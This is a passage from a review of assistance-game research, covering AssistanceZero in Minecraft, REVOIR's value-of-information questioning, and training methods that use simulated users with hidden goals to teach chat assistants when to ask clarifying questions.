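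The combined models still leave out part of the theory. They plan as if the assistant will do nothing, so they don't work out which action would best show it the goal. Any teaching comes from habits in the recordings. AssistanceZero therefore found a good response to a fixed user, but did not solve the full game, in which both players adapt to each other.

### Comparison with fine-tuning, and with real people

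Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by methods closer to those used for chatbots. For pretraining, they used the imitation model to generate 10,000 episodes, hid the blueprints, and trained a network to predict the next action. They then fine-tuned this network on recordings of the experienced player helping people, and tried 540 combinations of training settings.

A simulated person that combined imitation and planning needed 245 actions when working alone. The fine-tuned assistant built 3% of the house and reduced that number to 241, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and reduced it to 179.

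The difference is large, but the fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to imitate, whereas AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps with a simulated person. Chatbot developers have far more example conversations, so the gap would probably be smaller for them. Still, the comparison shows that an assistant can learn much more from a few recordings when its developers use them to build a simulated user it can practise with.

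Laidlaw et al. (2024), in *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, had already reported that the method worked with simulated people. For the 2025 paper, 16 real people each practised building a house, then built the same house four more times: once alone, once with each of the two AI assistants, and once with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint either. The researchers varied the order, since people get faster with practice, and did not tell participants which assistant they had.

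Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The sample of sixteen people is small, but the 90% confidence intervals for the two AI assistants (2.7–3.5 and 1.4–2.0) do not overlap.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one video that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the assistant has built stone walls one block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps break the rest. In other videos, it digs out a foundation that the person has outlined and continues a roof that the person has started. The assistant learned to accept corrections without a written rule because a person's correction is evidence about θ, which is how the theory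 predicts deference will arise.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that assistance games larger than toy problems can be solved approximately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described assistance games in July 2026 as "largely considered computationally intractable", which remains true of exact solutions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption in computer science, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible reward in their repeated version of the game. Their own algorithms take longer to run as the number of possible goals grows, so they would be useless with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, and nobody knows how close it comes to the best possible assistant. The human expert's higher rating suggests that it could be considerably better.

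Minecraft also made the problem easier than a conversation would, because a house divides into blocks. The network could represent its belief with 11,000 probabilities, ten for each position, instead of one for each possible house. The reward was exact, since a computer can count the blocks that differ from a blueprint, and there was no judge for the assistant to mislead.

The players also could not communicate in language, so the assistant never had to decide whether to ask a question. It could only watch, or build something and see whether the person broke it. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that solving an assistance game produces good clarifying questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* states that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle conversations and goals expressed in natural language. Laidlaw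 and colleagues have only sketched how developers might adapt the approach to language models.

Assistance games are also limited to cases where both players want the same thing. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, credit recent work with making assistance games scalable, but they could not use one to coach drone pilots because the learner and the coach have different rewards. The learner wants to fly well now, while the coach's goal is for the learner to fly well alone later.

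The paper doesn't compare its method with RLHF, which is its most important omission for chatbots. Single Minecraft actions are difficult to judge, and Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually has a single agent, so the extra person makes the standard techniques hard to apply. They add that fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the performance of RLHF.

These are fair reasons for not copying chatbot RLHF exactly, but the 2017 method, in which people compared short clips, might have worked. Raters who could see the blueprint could have compared longer clips of an assistant at work. A simulated person could have played the other builder, as in the rest of the study.

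Even so, a win over RLHF might have been hard to interpret. PPO failed in Minecraft even with the exact reward, so it would probably also have failed with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. AssistanceZero would then have won because of its search and goal predictions, regardless of the merits of rating single replies. The lay summary by Laidlaw and colleagues says the losing assistant was developed with techniques similar to those behind ChatGPT. This overstates the similarity, since that assistant never went through RLHF, the stage that assistance games are supposed to replace.

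Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised machine learning, has made small attempts to use the method. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* presented a public Minecraft assistant that followed the AssistanceZero set-up and retrained on each user's games. Gensyn has since discontinued the assistant, according to its *BlockAssist (Paused)*. *Introducing CodeAssist*, also from Gensyn, describes a research prototype for short programming exercises. In it, a small model learns from the user's edits when and how to help, and a fixed language model writes the suggestions. The announcement includes no measurements of how much this helps programmers.

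## Language models built to handle unknown user goals

The AssistanceZero paper ends with a proposal for extending its method from Minecraft to chat. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating the user's and assistant's messages as their actions, and the conversation so far as the state. The reward parameters θ would be a task description in ordinary language, taken from a large collection of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the user and be given the description, while the assistant would see only the messages. Another language model would use the description and the finished conversation to judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

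They left this for future work. Other researchers have built assistants from very similar parts, some to put the theory into practice and others without mentioning the theory. Most of these assistants are small experimental models, and the evidence that they help real people is mixed.

### An assistant that calculates whether to ask

REVOIR, a system from September 2026, is an explicit attempt to have a language model play an assistance game. Its designers, in Singapore and Oxford, describe it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. REVOIR wraps an ordinary language model in a calculation that it repeats before every message, with no additional training.

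The researchers start by defining a conversational assistance game. It follows the 2016 definition, except that the players take turns, the state includes the conversation, and θ is a written statement of what the user wants. For example, someone who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The reward is

R = G(s, θ) − C(a_user, a_assistant),

where G measures how well the final result meets the user's goal, and C is the burden of reading and writing messages. G pays out only when the conversation ends. In one version of the game, the assistant's answer ends it. In the other, the user can accept the answer or correct it.

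When REVOIR answers ambiguous questions, it chooses each message in four steps:

1. A language model lists five possible readings of the request and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Dividing each rating by the total gives the belief. If "clean this up" had just two readings, rated 7 and 3, the belief would be 0.7 and 0.3.
2. The model drafts an answer, scores it from 0 to 1 against each reading, and averages the scores using the belief. Subtracting the burden of reading the answer gives V_act, the value of acting now.
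3. The model drafts five questions. For each question, it imagines how a user with each reading would reply, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average score, minus the burden of the exchange, is V_ask.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if V_ask is greater than V_act. Otherwise it gives its answer.

Suppose tidying the formatting scores 1 on the first reading and 0 on the second, and asking subtracts a burden of 0.1. Then V_act is 0.7 and V_ask is 0.9, so REVOIR asks. Apart from this burden, a question can't lower the expected score of an assistant that always picks its best action, for the same reason that waiting was never worse in the off-switch game.

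When users can correct mistakes, REVOIR adds the value of a second attempt:

V_act = Ḡ + (1 − w) · E[score of the corrected answer − burden of the correction].

Here Ḡ is the average score of the first answer, w is the probability assigned to the most likely reading, and 1 − w is used as an estimate of the chance of a correction. If a correction lowers the score by 0.1, V_act in the spreadsheet example rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. REVOIR then tidies the formatting and lets the user object.

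This shortcut wrongly assumes that the chance of a correction doesn't depend on what the answer says. An answer that served both readings would score 1 and leave nothing to correct, but the formula would still add 0.27, bringing the total above the maximum possible reward. REVOIR is therefore biased towards acting when users can correct it, and the experiments don't separate this bias from good judgement.

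The belief also only roughly approximates what Bayes' rule would give. The researchers used ratings because the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text can change with typos and length. But ratings can be unreliable too. In the puzzle experiments by Poelitz and colleagues, the spread of a model's stated probabilities predicted its mistakes only slightly better than chance.

### What the calculation achieves

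REVOIR did best in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, where it had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences and 59% for users in the examples. A model fine-tuned for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about six percentage points. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly matching the assistant that always asked, with an eleventh as many questions.

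In this test, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before acting in the kitchen, while its competitors could mix questions and actions. Shah and colleagues had shown that this restriction reduces an assistance game to reward learning, so REVOIR's clearest success came in the restricted game. Its designers leave full mixing of questions and actions to future work.

The gains were less clear on a set of ambiguous factual questions. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a tight limit on message length, REVOIR scored 0.537 out of 1 for correctness and asked 1.9 questions on average. The same model, prompted to reason and then choose an action, scored 0.541 and asked 3.8 questions, but REVOIR processed about four times as much text. With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR answered more accurately than the prompted versions when the first answer was final.

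The researchers also tried a version that asked whichever question would reduce uncertainty most. With the highest limits on message length, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. Nothing in this version discouraged questions about facts of a user's intent that make no difference to the answer.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored higher when it answered directly than with any method that asked questions. Its direct answers covered several interpretations at once, for example by listing the actors who had played Santa in five productions. The scoring did not penalise length, so this strategy may suit someone reading at a desk better than someone listening to a voice assistant.

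Comparing final answers with correctable ones tests how a chatbot responds when mistakes become easier to repair but the requests stay the same, which studies of ordinary chatbots had not done. In an assistance game, the assistant should ask fewer questions when users can correct its answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and the most generous limits, REVOIR's questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, and users made about 1.3 corrections. The prompted version of the same model instead asked more questions, rising from 3.8 to 4.5. But at least one ordinary model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did respond as the theory predicts: it already asked few questions and almost stopped asking when users could correct it.

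More reasoning did not help ordinary models ask questions at better times. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to decide whether to ask the user for clarification.

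Language models, not real people, played REVOIR's users. REVOIR still performed fairly well when these simulated users dismissed a fifth of its requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." To check the simulation, people read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, often because the answer looked satisfactory even though it conflicted with what the user had meant. Real users may therefore fail to correct some mistakes that REVOIR predicts they will correct, which would make asking for clarification before answering more valuable.

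Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, also wrote *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) with Rachel Ma, Jingyi Qu and Andreea Bobu. REVOIR's designers cite it among the work on assistance games that they build on.

### Rewarding whole conversations

A developer can also put the hidden goal and the simulated user into training, so that the assistant learns when to ask and needs no extra calculation during a conversation. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues fine-tuned a model to ask questions that led to better answers. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi similarly used simulated users to teach an assistant when to ask in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025). In both cases, according to REVOIR's designers, the conversation ends once the assistant answers. Such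 training therefore can't teach an assistant to skip a question when the user could easily correct the answer.

A more general method came from researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, gave a simulated user a goal g, such as a target document, a programming problem or a maths problem. They told it to start with vague requests, save effort, and sometimes make mistakes. To score a possible reply m after a conversation h, they simulated how the conversation might continue and averaged the results:

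MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(whole conversation | g)].

The conversation-level reward R* is the sum of how well the result matches the target, a penalty for the amount of text, and a language model's rating of how engaging or interactive the assistant was. Lookahead was limited to two turns and three samples to save computation.

This is close to an assistance game with a fixed user. The score depends on g, but the assistant sees only h. Over many simulated conversations, the best reply is therefore the one that maximises

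Σ b(g) · MR(m | h, g),

where the sum runs over the goals and b(g) is how often goal g goes with a conversation like h. A well-trained assistant would choose its replies as though it held this belief, even though nobody had programmed one.

In one example, the simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model also deleted punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested, and the final program failed. The trained model first asked which options the user wanted, and its program passed every test. A judge of helpfulness rated the untrained model's opening guess above the trained model's question. Both replies scored zero on correctness alone, since the guess was wrong and the question wasn't an answer. Only the rewards based on simulated later turns strongly favoured the question.

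The trained assistants, built on Llama-3.1-8B, improved task performance by an average of 18.5% in relative terms over the same model prompted to ask questions. With the training method the researchers mostly highlight, the share of programs passing rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. The similarity of documents to their targets rose from 35.0 to 36.8 points out of 100.

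Wu and colleagues also tested the method with 201 people, who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of three assistants. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. One participant liked being asked about "things you never thought of". Another complained of having to repeat information, which suggests that some questions had no value.

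It is less clear how well the assistant targeted its questions. On a separate test, the trained assistant asked about 53% of ambiguous requests and 28% of clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the untrained model. An assistance game gives no reward for a question itself, but this assistant's reward includes interactivity, which the judge scores highest when the assistant asks all the relevant questions. That may have encouraged it to ask much more often in both cases.

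### Training an assistant on the price of a question

Researchers at Google put the penalty for asking into the instructions. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to choose between guessing, answering several readings at once, and asking. For example, a question about how many basketball championships Louisville has won could refer to the men's or the women's team. The reward for a conversation was

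R = accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer),

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The assistant saw α and β before it replied. If α is 20, a question is worth asking only if it raises expected accuracy by more than 20 points. This follows the same rule as an assistance game, with the user's burden stated as a number.

Berant and colleagues simulated many conversations for each request, grouped them by the assistant's sequence of actions, and averaged each group's reward over the possible readings of the request. They trained only on examples from the group with the highest average, because training on the individual conversations with the highest rewards would have brought back the problem of lucky guesses. On one of their two datasets, the average reward for ambiguous questions after one round of training was 2.0 with the grouping and −11.5 without it. On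 the other, which used financial documents, the grouping made little difference.

The averaging treats every reading as equally likely. If 70% of users wanted tidier formatting, this training would still use 50%, which would overestimate the chance of a wrong guess and teach the assistant to ask too often. Leike and colleagues' objection about who writes the prior applies here, even though the researchers never call their choice a prior.

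The results still match the theory better than those of most ordinary models. As α rose from 0 to 2 and then 20, the trained assistant, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, asked questions in 55%, 43% and 18% of conversations on the first dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same information without this training, asked questions more often as α rose, contrary to the theory, going from 24% to 34% and 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as the theory predicts, but its rate fell only from 34% to 22%. The trained assistant also behaved sensibly with values of α that it had not seen in training.

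This is a cleaner test than the notes about busy executives that Pu and colleagues gave Claude, because α doesn't specify when to guess. The setting was still easy, with a simulated user and at most one question per conversation. The assistant was better at adjusting how often it asked questions than at choosing which ones to drop. In cases where raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best sequence of actions, the assistant made the right change 45% of the time on the first dataset and 62% on the second.

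### Simulated users and real ones

The quality of an assistant trained this way is limited by the quality of its simulated partner. In Minecraft, assistants did better when their simulated partner imitated people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same holds for chat.

A language model summarised what each user had wanted in a real conversation, and this summary served as the goal. The simulated user and the judges saw the summary, but the assistant did not. Every assistant started as the same 3-billion-parameter model and learned from the same judges, so only the simulated user differed. One simulated user was a language model told to act as a user, as in Wu and colleagues' method. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that people had sent to chatbots.

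In May 2026, the researchers reported a test in which 283 people each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained model, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58% against the untrained model and 57% against the assistant trained with the role-playing user.

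The role-play-trained assistant's score rose from 68.5 out of 100 before training to 88.5 afterwards when tested with the role-playing model it had trained with. With the fine-tuned user model, it scored only 72.9, while the other assistant scored 82.5. People rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, whereas role-playing models tend to be cooperative and tidy. Training with a more capable role-playing model did not significantly improve the assistants, but training with a larger fine-tuned user model did.

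This weakens the evidence from REVOIR and from Berant and colleagues, because only simulated users talked to those assistants. It doesn't refute Wu and colleagues' finding that people liked an assistant trained with a role-playing user. The two studies used different models and rewards, so role-play may be good enough in some cases. But a high score with a simulated user is poor evidence that an assistant helps people.

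Suh and colleagues also didn't measure whether their assistants asked better questions. The largest gains on a separate benchmark came in creative writing, and participants praised replies for being natural or well organised. The training may have improved the assistants' writing more than their handling of uncertainty.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe fine-tuning the simulated user on real chats as an optional part of their recipe, but results from Suh and colleagues suggest that developers should treat it as central.

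### The same design with and without the theory

These methods have very similar designs, whether or not they refer to assistance games.

| Method | Hidden goal | Simulated user | What counts as success | Cites assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe by Laidlaw and colleagues | Task description | Prompted model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats | Task completed by the end | Yes |
| REVOIR | Written intent or set of preferences | Prompted model | Quality of the result, minus the burden of messages | Yes |
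| Wu and colleagues | Target document or problem | Prompted model | Match with the target, brevity and interactivity | No |
| Berant and colleagues | One of several readings of a question | Prompted model | Accuracy, minus penalties for questions and words | No |
| Suh and colleagues | Summary of a real user's intent | Prompted or fine-tuned model | Judges' rating of the conversation | Yes |

Wu and colleagues compare their reward to methods for estimating cause and effect and cite a 1968 article on how librarians work out what a visitor is looking for. Berant and colleagues motivate their reward with the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as necessary and avoiding ambiguity. Neither paper's reference list includes CIRL or other work on assistance games. Both teams may still have known about the theory, but they could have reached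 this design without it. Anyone who wants an assistant to do well over a whole conversation needs someone to talk to it and a goal to score it against, and the goal must be hidden for the assistant to have anything to find out.

Suh and colleagues have a closer connection to assistance games. They work at Berkeley, received computing resources from Russell's research centre, and cite the AssistanceZero paper when they explain that the assistant can't directly observe what the user wants. But most of the earlier training work they build on comes from dialogue research.

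### What the learning algorithms guarantee

None of these systems has been proven to play nearly optimally. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published algorithms with such a proof in July 2026, but for a much simpler game. In each round, the user has a new θ and takes one action. The assistant sees the action and responds with its own, and both players see the reward. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best pair of fixed policies.

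Trying every pair of policies would be hopeless even in small games. With ten goals, five possible messages and five possible responses, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs. The researchers instead think of the assistant's policy as a menu S that attaches one response to each message. A user with a given θ picks the best item, so the menu is worth

V_θ(S) = max over items in S of r(message, response; θ).

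A new item adds less value when the menu already contains something similar. For example, a second way to tidy a spreadsheet helps less than the first. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient methods exist for finding good solutions to problems that have it.

The factor 1 − 1/e appears when such a method turns a blended solution into a definite menu. Suppose the blended solution gives each of k messages a 1/k chance of carrying a response that some user needs. If the algorithm chooses separately for each message, the chance that none of them carries it is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which approaches 1/e, or 37%, as k grows. The chance that at least one does is therefore at least 63%. The researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, assuming that RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

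Learning is also slow. The average shortfall from the benchmark over T rounds falls roughly as T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the user announce a change of policy, the exponent becomes −1/2, and the same cut takes about 100 times as many rounds.

Chatbots don't meet the conditions for this guarantee, which requires the user to follow a particular algorithm and the assistant to see the true reward after every round. Each round also has its own θ and allows only one action from each player, so the assistant can't ask a question and then use the answer. The researchers list long interactions with a fixed goal as a possible extension. Their proofs are more relevant to how two cooperating programs could learn to understand each other than to when a chatbot should ask someone what they meant.

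### Signs of use in released assistants

None of these papers reports that a company uses its method in a released assistant. Researchers at Microsoft and Google helped write two of them, so some people at major developers know how to train assistants this way. But the experiments in those two papers used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2, not the models behind the companies' main products. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude's training in asking clarifying questions involves simulated users with hidden goals. Companies publish few details of their training, so they may use such methods without reporting it.

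A developer would have practical reasons to hesitate before using these methods. REVOIR processes several times as much text per conversation as a simple prompted assistant. Training on whole conversations also requires simulating them, and Berant and colleagues ran 192 simulated conversations for each request. The simulated user also needs to resemble the company's real users, so the company needs records of real conversations and the right to train on them.

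The penalty for asking is also hard to set. Berant and colleagues gave their assistant exact values of α and β, but real users don't supply such numbers, and the right values may change when the same person gets into a car and switches to voice. The researchers suggest inferring the values from people's preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work. Until developers can do that, an assistant trained to weigh the burden of a question would still depend on someone else's estimate of that burden.
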